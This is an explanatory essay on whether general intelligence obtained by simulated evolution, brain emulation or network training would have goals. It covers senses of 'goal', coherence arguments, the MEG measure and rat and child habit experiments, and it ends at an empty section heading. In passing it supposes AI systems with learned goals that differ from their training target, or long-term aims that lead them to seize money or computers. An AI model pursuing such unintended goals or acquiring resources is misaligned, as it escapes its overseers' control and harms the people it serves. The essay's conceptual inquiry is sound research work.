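# Would general intelligence from simulated evolution or brain emulation have goals?

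## What is undesigned general intelligence, and why ask whether it has goals?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones. Human beings are the standard example. *General intelligence*, an online explainer, compares them with bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct. A person who has seen both can imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about flight and diving. Human ancestors faced no selection for either, yet people in aircraft and submersibles now fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale.

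Researchers disagree about what a machine must do to count as generally intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, require it to match or exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AGI versus broad shallow intelligence*, adds that it must be about as resourceful and reliable as a person. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) uses a more demanding definition, which requires the ability to set one's own goals. Under that definition, a machine without its own goals would not be generally intelligent, whatever it could invent or prove. This would settle whether general intelligence can exist without goals before anyone looked at the evidence, whereas a definition based on learning and problem-solving leaves the question open.

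Researchers also disagree about how to build general intelligence. The computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes a "manual" approach, in which people discover the components of intelligence and then work out how to fit them together. He contrasts it with an algorithm that produces general AI by itself, and argues that the history of the field favours the second approach. In computer vision, for instance, researchers first tried to program sight by hand. They then designed the visual features and let a machine learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they let it learn the entire system, which worked better.

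An undesigned route is a way of making an intelligent system without anyone writing out its reasoning. The three main routes are evolutionary search, brain emulation and neural network training.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is a loop of copying, random variation and selection inside a computer. Suppose a program starts with a thousand small neural networks whose connections have random strengths. It lets each network steer a simulated creature through a maze and records a score. It then deletes the worst nine hundred, makes nine copies of each survivor, changes a few connections at random in every copy, and begins again. Most changes do harm or make no difference. The few helpful changes spread through the population, and after thousands of rounds some networks may solve mazes by a method no person devised.

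Fitness is whatever determines which variants the loop copies. It can be a score that a programmer sets, as in the maze, or survival and reproduction in a simulated world where programs compete for space or energy.

Clune calls natural evolution an existence proof for this route, since a very simple process produced the human mind. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, every civilisation that evolved will find evolution in its past, even if intelligence is so hard to evolve that almost no planet with life ever gets it. They also estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution by brute force. They deliberately counted high, starting with about 10^24 neurons in all the insects alive at any one time and multiplying by ten to allow for other animals. Simulating the resulting 10^25 neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within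 one year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The most powerful supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16, and they judged that another century of progress at the historical rate would not close the gap.

Engineers could avoid much of this computation. They need not evolve a metabolism or an immune system, and they could select directly for abstract reasoning in an artificial environment quite unlike the ancestral one. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether such savings would come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. It seems to follow that any search people can feasibly run will be a heavily abridged version of evolution, with a fitness measure and an environment they choose. It is far from obvious whether animal drives would reappear under those conditions.

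### Brain emulation

Whole brain emulation relies on copying a brain rather than on search. It is one of the routes to machine intelligence that Bostrom surveys in *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises, and Clune calls the general strategy the "mimic path". Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. Software would trace the neurons and their connections through the images, assign each neuron a mathematical model of how it fires, and run the combined model as a program connected to a simulated or robotic body. If the model were detailed enough, the program would behave as the original brain would have.

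The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how detailed the model is. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 operations per second for a very simple model of one neuron and 1,200,000 for an electrically realistic one. A human brain has just under 10^11 neurons, so the whole brain would need roughly 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and a still finer model of each cell would add three or four orders of magnitude. Emulation would still need only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to re-run evolution. The hard parts are scanning the brain and knowing which biological details matter. Whoever builds the emulation has to know how single neurons behave, but not how billions of them together produce a thought.

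A partial emulation would model only some brain structures, for example the cortex without the deeper structures that drive motivation. This is the most direct proposal for reproducing a brain's intelligence without its wants.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. The textbook Deep Learning with Python, in *Future of AI*, describes such models as "big, parametric curves" fitted to data. The fitting is done by gradient descent, a procedure that measures the network's error on some examples, works out for each weight which direction of change would reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. In symbols, with L for the error, w for a weight and η for the step size:

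new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

A network with a single weight, w, illustrates the procedure. Its output is 2w, the correct output is 6, and the error is the square of the difference. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16. The slope of the error is then −16, and subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises the weight to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error is 5.76. A second step raises the output to 4.56, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 6. Training a large language model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way. In the first stage of training, the error is higher when the network gave less probability to the word that actually came next.

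Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust a system's parameters, while evolutionary search makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. In both, people specify a measure of success and accept whatever internal machinery does well on it.

People still contribute to systems whose intelligence is undesigned. Roitblat (2025) argues that humans solve most of the problem before training begins, because they supply a well-structured task, the network's architecture and the data, and leave the model only simple computations such as gradient descent. He takes this as a reason to doubt that such models can reach general intelligence. One can accept his description without sharing that doubt, and a version of it also applies to evolutionary search, where somebody has to write the fitness measure and build the simulated world. "Undesigned" therefore describes only the reasoning of the finished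 system. Its makers may have designed nearly everything around that reasoning, and their choices can influence whether goals appear.

### Two meanings of "shallow"

Shallow general intelligence is general intelligence that people obtain by search or copying, without understanding how it works. Clune thinks his own preferred route would probably produce a complex machine "whose inner workings we do not understand". The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, does not use it in his notes on a 2011 interview with the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Nor does it appear in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a longer exchange with one of the institute's donors about what form a general AI would take.

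"Shallow" in this label describes the makers' understanding, though elsewhere in the literature it usually describes the machine's. In a discussion of the language model GPT-3 between two AI safety researchers (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Richard Ngo referred to its "shallow pattern-memorisation" abilities, and Eliezer Yudkowsky said that AI had found a "subhumanly shallow kind of thinking". Yudkowsky complained that GPT-3 could rearrange sentences about economics or science but could not invent anything, not even a handaxe in a world that had never had one. Marcus later proposed "broad, shallow intelligence" as a name for language models in general, arguing that they find the right kind of wording for almost any problem without deeply understanding what the words mean. These judgments were about particular generations of models, which newer ones have since replaced.

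Either meaning can easily apply without the other. An emulated physicist would think as deeply as the original, though the technicians who made the scan might have no theory of thought. A program that picks its replies from a list understands nothing, even though its author may understand exactly how it works.

The second meaning does bear on goals, however. Ngo offered two pictures of scientific discovery. In the first, a scientist has to be strongly goal-directed in forming and testing hypotheses. In the second, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' consequences in the world. Yudkowsky replied that the first picture is true and the second false. Ngo thought the first probably fitted human scientists better, but he was unsure how far this was an accident of evolution having hardly optimised humans for science. If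 Yudkowsky is right, pattern-matching without goals will not be enough for the hardest intellectual work. But a system could be very capable and still have no goals if the second picture is even partly true.

### Why goals are in question

Someone who designs a system part by part can leave goals out. A weather model contains equations for air and heat and a routine that prints the results. No part of it ranks one kind of weather above another, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code.

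Someone who creates an intelligence through simulated evolution or brain emulation does not choose how it works inside. An evolutionary loop that rewards success in mazes will keep a network that pursues the exit as readily as one that runs through a set of fixed turns, provided the two score equally well. A brain scan records the circuits behind hunger and ambition along with those behind arithmetic, and someone who cannot tell them apart cannot remove the first kind. Inspecting the finished product is of limited help, because it is an enormous collection of connection strengths.

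Behaviour can also mislead us about whether a system has goals. Yudkowsky remarked that a person walking does not plan to walk, but learned as a baby from falling over, and that the person's ancestors left fewer descendants if they fell more often. The walk serves an end well, though the walker does not have that end in mind. A system is goal-directed, in the sense that matters here, when it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, so that its behaviour changes when the outcome or the route to it changes. Selection can also produce habits, which are responses that a situation triggers whatever their outcome is currently worth. Habits and goal-directed behaviour may look the same until circumstances change.

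### Four possible outcomes

The simplest possibility is that the system has no goals. It might be a predictor, which outputs what is likely to happen or be said without choosing actions to bring anything about. Karnofsky imagined such a predictor in 2011, a computer that would run the human prediction algorithm on better hardware and report its results much as a route planner does. A system made up entirely of habits would also have no goals, though habits alone may not be enough for general intelligence.

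An emulation might instead inherit its goals from the brain it copies. A faithful emulation of a person would presumably want what that person wanted, at least at first. Whether a partial emulation would have goals is less certain, because that depends on where in the brain motivation resides and whether the remaining structures can function without it.

A third possibility is that the search forms goals. For example, simulated creatures might be selected for how much food they collect in a world where all the food is green. Selection might produce creatures that seek food or creatures that seek green things, and their scores in that world would not distinguish the two. A goal that a system acquires through selection or training is called a learned goal, and it may differ from what the system was selected or trained to do.

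Finally, users might add goals to a system that had none. Jaan Tallinn replied to Karnofsky that anybody could connect a predictor to a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve some result and then carry out that action. The combined system would pursue an outcome even though the predictor itself had not changed.

These outcomes can occur together. An emulated worker with inherited ambitions may also take instructions from an employer, and a network that acquired a goal in training may end up running in a loop that a user set up for a different goal.

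The answer matters for forecasting because a general AI without goals would change the world through the people who consult it, whereas one with goals could start doing things nobody asked for. It matters for safety because precautions for an AI without goals concern who uses it and what they connect it to, while precautions for one with goals must also address what it is trying to achieve.

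## What counts as having a goal?

The standard philosophical theory of agency defines an agent as something that can act intentionally, that is, in ways we can explain by mental states such as goals. The theory does not specify when a machine has such states. Researchers use at least three accounts of when it does, and a system may have a goal on one account but not on another.

### The behavioural, mechanistic and long-term senses

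The behavioural account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Suppose a mouse in a corridor always goes to whichever end has cheese. The hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts every move, so on this account we are justified in saying it has that goal, whatever is going on inside it.

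On the mechanistic account, having a goal requires an inner state that represents an outcome and helps cause the choice. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) links this account to a tradition in the philosophy of action that treats an agent's reasons as causes of what it does. For Dennett, by contrast, a reason is the best explanation an observer could give. Someone who holds the mechanistic account would look in the mouse's brain for a state that represents the cheese, then check whether altering it changes the mouse's route. Choosing actions for their expected outcomes is goal-directedness in this sense, though behaviour can still be evidence of it.

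In the stricter, long-term sense, a system has a goal only if it pursues an aim across different situations and over long periods. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a timed chess game in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). A player who cares most about winning that game should not use the time to gather resources to invest in better chess, but a player who wants to be champion in ten years might. Many worries about AI systems seizing money or computers assume long-term aims like the second player's.

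Grace also argues that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A perfect utility maximiser always does whatever best serves a fixed evaluation of outcomes, but the calculations this requires are intractable, so no physical system can be one. She calls real systems that push towards outcomes "pseudo-agents", and she includes humans. Her spectrum starts with an ordinary thermostat, continues with one that intelligently controls the windows, and much further along includes a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

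### Four test cases

The three senses give different verdicts on some simple systems.

| System | Behavioural sense | Mechanistic sense | Long-term sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but a description of the switch predicts just as well | Doubtful | No |
| Lookup table that plays perfect noughts and crosses | Yes | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that imitates a person | Yes, often with the person's own goals | Unclear without looking inside | Only if something carries an aim from one situation to the next |

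The thermostat is a doubtful case because its dial holds a kind of target. A simple model switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. But it contains no information about what the heating does, so if an electrician wired the switch to an air conditioner, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely. A system that chose its actions for their expected results would stop once it had evidence that the room was getting colder.

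Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a programmer can store a best move for each in a table. An opponent will predict the table's moves well by assuming that it is trying to win. The programmer had the goal of winning, but the table contains only positions and moves, and nothing in it represents a win. If the players agree that three in a row now loses, the table will still give the same moves.

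Grace imagines a much larger system of this type, in which a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North" together keep a house tidy. She would not expect it to discover new ways of tidying or to work reliably in unfamiliar circumstances. A fixed list of responses has no entry for situations its makers did not foresee, so such tables are limited evidence about general intelligence, which includes the ability to solve new problems. They can show that a system could, in principle, behave successfully without inner goals. But a system that handles new situations has to compute its responses somehow, and that computation may or may not involve representing outcomes.

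A conventional chess engine represents the possible outcomes of its moves. It generates the legal moves, looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position and plays the move that leads to the best one. If a programmer reverses the sign of those scores, the same engine will play to lose. But its goal covers only the current game. The engine does not try to get a faster processor for the next game, because its calculations do not include that game.

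The hardest of the four cases is the imitator. Suppose a program has read a novelist's letters and now writes the next one. If the novelist was trying to get a loan, we can predict the letter fairly well by assuming that the program wants a loan. We can predict it equally well by assuming that the program writes whatever the novelist would have written, and this assumption also works when the novelist wanted something else. To imitate a person accurately, the program probably needs some representation of what that person wants. On the mechanistic account, it matters whether this representation drives the program's own choices or only serves as information about somebody else, and we can't determine which from the letters alone.

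Whether undesigned general intelligence would have goals therefore depends heavily on what "goal" means. Systems that succeed in evolutionary search will nearly always behave as if they wanted a high score, or something that usually comes with one, so they will have goals in the behavioural sense. They might not have goals in the mechanistic sense, since a network that gets through a maze may only be following a fixed sequence of turns. Even a network with goals in the mechanistic sense might lack long-term aims, since it could solve every maze without any tendency to influence what happens afterwards. A faithful emulation of an adult human would presumably have goals in all three senses.

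### Why consistent behaviour does not settle the matter

One well-known argument tries to infer that an intelligent system has goals without examining its internal workings. It relies on expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks actions by their probability-weighted average utility. Coherence arguments aim to show that anyone whose choices don't fit any such set of utilities is exposed to pointless losses.

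Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap he prefers. If he starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving him with his original stamp and three pence poorer. An agent much more intelligent than we are would presumably have removed any such fault we could notice, so it should look to us as if it maximises expected utility. This may seem to imply that it must have a goal.

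The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejected this last step. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct a utility function that any behaviour whatsoever maximises. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far and a for an action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less. A robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect maximiser of the function that gives 1 for each of its twitches. The collector is a perfect maximiser too, if we suppose he values that exact sequence of trades. We can write the function only when we already know what the system would do, so it doesn't help us predict anything new.

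The construction works because utility may depend on the entire history. If the collector's utility depended only on a snapshot of the world, such as which stamp he holds and how much money he has, and he preferred more money to less, trading in a circle would no longer maximise it. Shah grants that the theory constrains behaviour more when preferences are about snapshots, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system must have such preferences.

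He also maintains that a system without goals could in principle be intelligent. One part of the twitching robot might predict the future very accurately and contain full information about how to change it, while a separate, unconnected part produces the movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but he argues that this gives us a reason to expect goals based on who builds intelligent systems and how, rather than on intelligence alone. Evolutionary search would be unlikely to produce the machine either, because predictions that never affect behaviour cannot raise fitness.

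Shah makes an exception for a system that maximises a utility function explicitly represented inside it, and the chess engine nearly fits this description. He expects such a system to be goal-directed most of the time, because an explicit function has to be fairly simple. A 2019 response, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces his argument to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that some behaviour is not goal-directed. It accepts that the argument is technically sound but says the argument leaves out an important connection between coherence and goals.

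The main reply came from Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agrees that coherence does not logically rule out any behaviour, but thinks that what matters is how it changes the probabilities of different behaviours. She also argues that a system can look coherent from outside while being incoherent inside. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. These purchases would be coherent if the program valued exactly that sequence. But if it actually favours good memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently from one purchase to the next, it has wasted money by its own standards.

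Grace describes three ways such a program could come under pressure to be more coherent. It might notice the waste and revise its own preferences, its makers or a selection process might correct it, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the revised program to want roughly what it wanted before, with less internal conflict. A creature that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to perform some exact sequence of trades. Because it wastes less, the revised program will also be more effective at pursuing whatever it favours.

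The reply is persuasive, but it assumes that the system already has something like preferences. Grace herself says that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a creature without preferences, though its makers and competitors could still exert similar pressure. She also does not claim to have shown that advanced AI will be goal-directed. The strength of the pressure is unknown, and she notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In her later essay, Grace adds a case in which self-correction fails. A creature prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict about oranges and lowers their value to that of pears, its preferences are still circular. The coherence argument therefore gives some reason to think that a system with half-formed goals will develop clearer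 ones, but much less reason to think that a system without goals will acquire them.

### A formal measure of goal-directedness

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, a useful measure has to ask how well a particular goal explains what a system does. MacDermott and colleagues developed one from Dennett's account, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two ways of predicting a system's decisions. One prediction assumes that the system is pursuing a given goal with some degree of competence, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. MEG is the amount by which the goal improves the prediction:

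MEG_U(π) = max over π\* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π\*(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here U is the utility function that represents the goal, and π is the system's actual behaviour, given as the probability of each option in each situation. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the sum has one term for each decision.

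Π_U is the set of predictions that the goal generates. For every level of success that is attainable, it contains the most random behaviour that reaches that level. Randomness is what "entropy" measures, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids building in any assumption beyond the goal and the level of success. This allows a clumsy system to count as pursuing a goal. For a single decision d in situation s, each prediction has the form

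π\*(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

The number β stands for competence. When β is zero, the predicted choice is random, and as β grows, the best option becomes more likely.

Take the mouse with two options, where reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse takes the better option with probability p. The prediction that fits best gives that option the same probability p, and the score reduces to

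MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the first two terms are zero and the score is at its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2 and the first two terms come to −0.50. The score is then about 0.19, only a little more than a quarter of the maximum. A mouse that chooses at random scores −0.69 + 0.69 = 0.

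A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and consistent avoidance is also unlikely to happen by accident. They note that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

Multiplying all the utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. The score is zero for any outcome that the system's decisions cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions because each one can add evidence of a goal. Ten independent choices between two options could give a score of up to 6.9. Researchers who do not know what the goal might be can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score.

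MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They first replaced between 10% and 90% of a capable agent's moves with random ones, and the score fell towards zero as the randomness increased. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured optimal agents for each version. The score for the official goal fell as the task became easier, since success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The maximum score across all possible goals stayed high, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those particular squares.

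The measure avoids Shah's construction only if researchers choose suitable outcomes to measure. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. If researchers instead overlook the outcome that the system is pursuing, the score would be misleadingly low. The method also requires running many different behaviours in the system's environment, which may be impractical outside small simulations.

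MEG depends only on behaviour, so a lookup table and a search program that make the same moves with the same probabilities get the same score. It also measures behaviour only in the circumstances tested, so two nearly identical systems can score very differently if an early choice takes them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might find goals that persist when circumstances change by examining a network's internal algorithms, but they consider that research to be at an early stage.

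### Is goal-directedness relative to the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can measure goals objectively, either by observing a system's behaviour or by inspecting its internals. They argue that a score describes how well the researcher's chosen model fits the system, not a property the system has by itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are technical: a mouse in a grid without cheese, a stone that supposedly craves cheese, and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. In each case random behaviour does as well as the best behaviour, so success does not distinguish a system that is trying from one that is not. These examples are weak objections to MEG, which gives all three a score of zero when the utility function reflects that no choice makes a difference. Rajcic and Søgaard consider such problems easy to address, and mention work by Everitt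 and colleagues that first estimates what a system is capable of and then measures how far it uses that capability on a task.

A more serious objection is that behaviour cannot settle exactly which goal a system has. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Its behaviour in one corridor fits all of these descriptions, and one can always add more detail. Experiments can rule out some of them, for instance by swapping the cheese for another food or feeding the mouse beforehand, but no finite set of experiments will rule out all the alternatives. Still, we can have good evidence that a system has a goal without knowing exactly which one. If the mouse takes a new route whenever someone blocks the old one, and stops when the food is gone, that is evidence of a goal even if we cannot say whether the goal is cheese or food in general.

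Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the models behind MEG treat one agent at a time. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to anticipate the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In practice, this severely limits the measurement of AI systems that interact with people and with one another. It does not show that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard warn against treating a failure to measure something as evidence of its absence.

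They argue against the mechanistic account on the grounds that different internal arrangements can produce the same goal, so wanting cheese need not correspond to a single inner pattern. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse that finds cheese represents only something yellow. They cite research on mice whose brain cells appeared to track progress through a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. This is a reason to look for other kinds of inner state too, but it doesn't establish whether those states cause the behaviour. An experimenter can test that by interfering with the states.

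Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The second program did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not directly encode goals. However, the networks only sorted data points into classes and took no actions to bring anything about. The result shows that one way of reading weights failed on very simple systems, which is weak evidence about agents or about methods that examine a network's activity while it is making a choice.

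Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is most convincing against the idea that a single number can measure how goal-directed a system is in itself. Anyone reporting a score has to state which outcomes, options and surroundings they assumed. Given the same assumptions, everyone who does the calculation will get the same score, such as 0.19 for the mouse that is right 80% of the time. Rajcic and Søgaard do not call such measures misguided, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the methods only where they fit. They would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is.

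## Is all existing intelligence goal-directed?

Another argument for expecting goals starts from the intelligent creatures that already exist. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every general intelligence we know of is goal-directed.
2. An artificial general intelligence would resemble these cases in whatever makes them goal-directed.
3. An artificial general intelligence would therefore probably be goal-directed.

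Rohin Shah considered this argument in 2019, after rejecting the coherence argument. He accepted that humans, and perhaps animals, seem quite goal-directed, and that this is some evidence about the systems people will build. But he thought the evidence was weak, for two reasons. Humans may be the only clear case, and a correlation between two traits in a sample of one shows very little. Every known case also came from evolution, which he described as a relatively stupid blind search over a large space, and engineers could use a different method.

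### How much would more cases add?

The sample grows if some other animals count as intelligent. Shah mentioned octopuses, because their evolutionary history and nervous systems differ so much from ours. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal, and an octopus has most of its neurons in its arms. Corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, might also count. Their line separated from ours roughly 320 million years ago, and some crows make hooked tools from twigs. Neither group can solve nearly as wide a range of problems as humans can, so counting them requires a looser standard of general intelligence.

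Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of what the extra cases are worth. Let p be the unknown proportion of general intelligences that are goal-directed, and suppose we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely before we look. If n independent cases all turn out to be goal-directed, the probability that the next one will be is

P(next) = ∫₀¹ pⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

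With no cases, the rule gives 1/2. Humans alone raise this to 2/3, and five independent cases would raise it to 6/7, or about 86%.

Intelligent animals probably provide more than one independent test of whether intelligence can develop without motivation, but far fewer tests than there are intelligent species. Humans, elephants and dolphins are all mammals and inherited much of the same machinery for hunger and fear. Crows and humans evolved intelligence separately, but their last common ancestor already looked for food and avoided danger, so both lines added intelligence to an animal that had something like wants. They show that intelligence can develop in animals that already have motivation, but they are not two separate tests of whether motivation is necessary. Octopuses are a better test because the ancestor we share with them was much simpler, though it presumably moved towards food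 too.

### Why neither figure carries over to AI

Laplace's rule applies to the next case from the same source. Suppose an inspector tests five bolts from a factory and finds that all are steel. Under the rule, the probability that the factory's next bolt is steel is 6/7. For a bolt from a different factory, she has no cases, so the probability is 1/2. To improve on that estimate, she would have to find out why the first factory uses steel and whether the second has the same reason.

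Natural selection helps explain why intelligent animals have goals. An animal that reasoned brilliantly but never looked for food would leave no descendants, so we should expect every evolved intelligence to have goals, whether or not intelligence requires them. The fact that intelligent animals have goals is therefore only weak evidence that intelligence requires goals, and finding a hundred more such species would add little.

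How far this objection weakens the argument depends on how people build the AI. Shah said that the existing cases made him more wary of evolutionary searches over large spaces, though not much more confident that every good AI system must be goal-directed. A simulated world in which programs compete to survive has a good deal in common with the process that produced the known cases, more than a search for high scores on reasoning puzzles does. We hardly need the induction for a faithful brain emulation, since it copies one of the known cases. Gradient descent on text differs from all of these, and language models may already be the first evidence about what it produces.

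### Do rats press levers because they want the food?

The first premise also needs checking, because an animal that seems to be pursuing a goal may be acting out of habit. Psychologists test for this with a method called outcome devaluation, in which they make an outcome worthless to the animal and see whether the animal stops working for it.

*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes the classic experiment, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for food pellets, and they also received a different food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the pellets and others an aversion to the free food, while the rats had no access to the lever. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but without delivering any food. The rats with an aversion to the pellets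 pressed significantly less than the others.

The free food provides a comparison. Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference between them. Because the final test withheld food, the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they remembered about the lever with how they now felt about the pellets. A habit of pressing would have persisted, since nothing about the lever had changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rats have goals in the mechanistic sense, at least for some actions and some of the time.

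In 1982, Adams trained one group of rats for 100 rewarded presses and another for 500 before devaluing the food. After the devaluation, the rats with 100 presses cut back, but those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. Assuming that the rats with more training wanted the pellets had predicted their behaviour well for hundreds of presses, but they kept pressing when they no longer wanted them.

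Overtraining does not always make rats insensitive to the value of the food they work for. Colwill and Rescorla found in the 1980s that when rats have two actions that earn different foods, they stay sensitive to the value of each food despite long training. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested whether experiencing two foods was enough to cause this. They gave two groups similar amounts of each food, but only one group had a choice of actions, and only that group remained goal-directed. They concluded that having to choose keeps an animal's behaviour sensitive to its outcomes.

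Other experiments support this. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 training sessions, although individual rats changed in different directions over time. By contrast, in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever's appearance signalled the start of each trial, and 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but lost that sensitivity within six. Rats have even shown both kinds of control at once, pressing a lever out of habit while still pulling a chain only when they wanted what it delivered. So practice matters less than the original result suggests, and a strong cue or the lack of an alternative can matter more.

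Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) later offered a different account of habits in *Habits as action sequences*. They propose that practice joins single actions into a sequence that the animal selects as a unit, much as a person types a familiar password without choosing each letter. The animal may start the sequence to reach a goal, but it does not evaluate each step separately, so it can fail to take into account that something partway through has lost its value. On this account, a goal-directed process uses habits as tools, so they are a weaker counterexample to the first premise than they appear to be.

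### Habits in people

Small children can also act without regard to outcomes. Klossek and colleagues tested 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of two butterflies on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. Half of the children always saw both butterflies and could choose between them, while the other half saw one at a time. After about ten clips of each cartoon, the experimenters bored the children with one cartoon by showing its three clips five times. Then the children could touch either butterfly for a minute, but no clips played. The children who had been able to choose during training preferred the butterfly that had played the other cartoon. Those who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no such preference, even though they had been trained for only about twenty trials.

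The evidence that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits in adults is weak. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were full. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. Later attempts to reproduce the difference failed. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failures to produce habits by overtraining. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a test in which responding prevented the reward, but it did not reveal habits either.

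Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many apparent habits in the snack experiments served goals that the experimenters had overlooked. Someone who is full may keep pressing to take the food home, do well in the experiment or relieve boredom. They therefore rewarded 107 students with money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. The 52 students who had trained for three days adjusted as well as the 55 who had trained for one, and most people in both groups behaved as if they were goal-directed. Responses that looked habitual were more common among participants who had misunderstood the devaluation instructions. The researchers also reanalysed data from two of the earlier snack experiments, and again found that such responses depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

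People also act out of habit. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver who turns onto the usual road despite knowing that construction has blocked it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also cite experiments in which people acted out of habit when they had to respond very quickly, but the same people were goal-directed when they had more time. People seem to fall back on habits when they have no time to think, and can usually override them when they do.

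The first premise is therefore false if it means that everything an intelligent animal does is goal-directed. But habits are a poor model for intelligence without goals. They work well in familiar, stable conditions, but the driver's habit fails when the road is closed. Finding another route is the kind of problem that requires general intelligence, and the driver has to consider where each road leads. In the animals we know, flexible problem-solving and attention to outcomes usually occur together, though this finding covers only evolved brains. Even in humans, some patients with brain damage lose most of their motivation but keep much of their intellect.

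### Wasps and slime moulds

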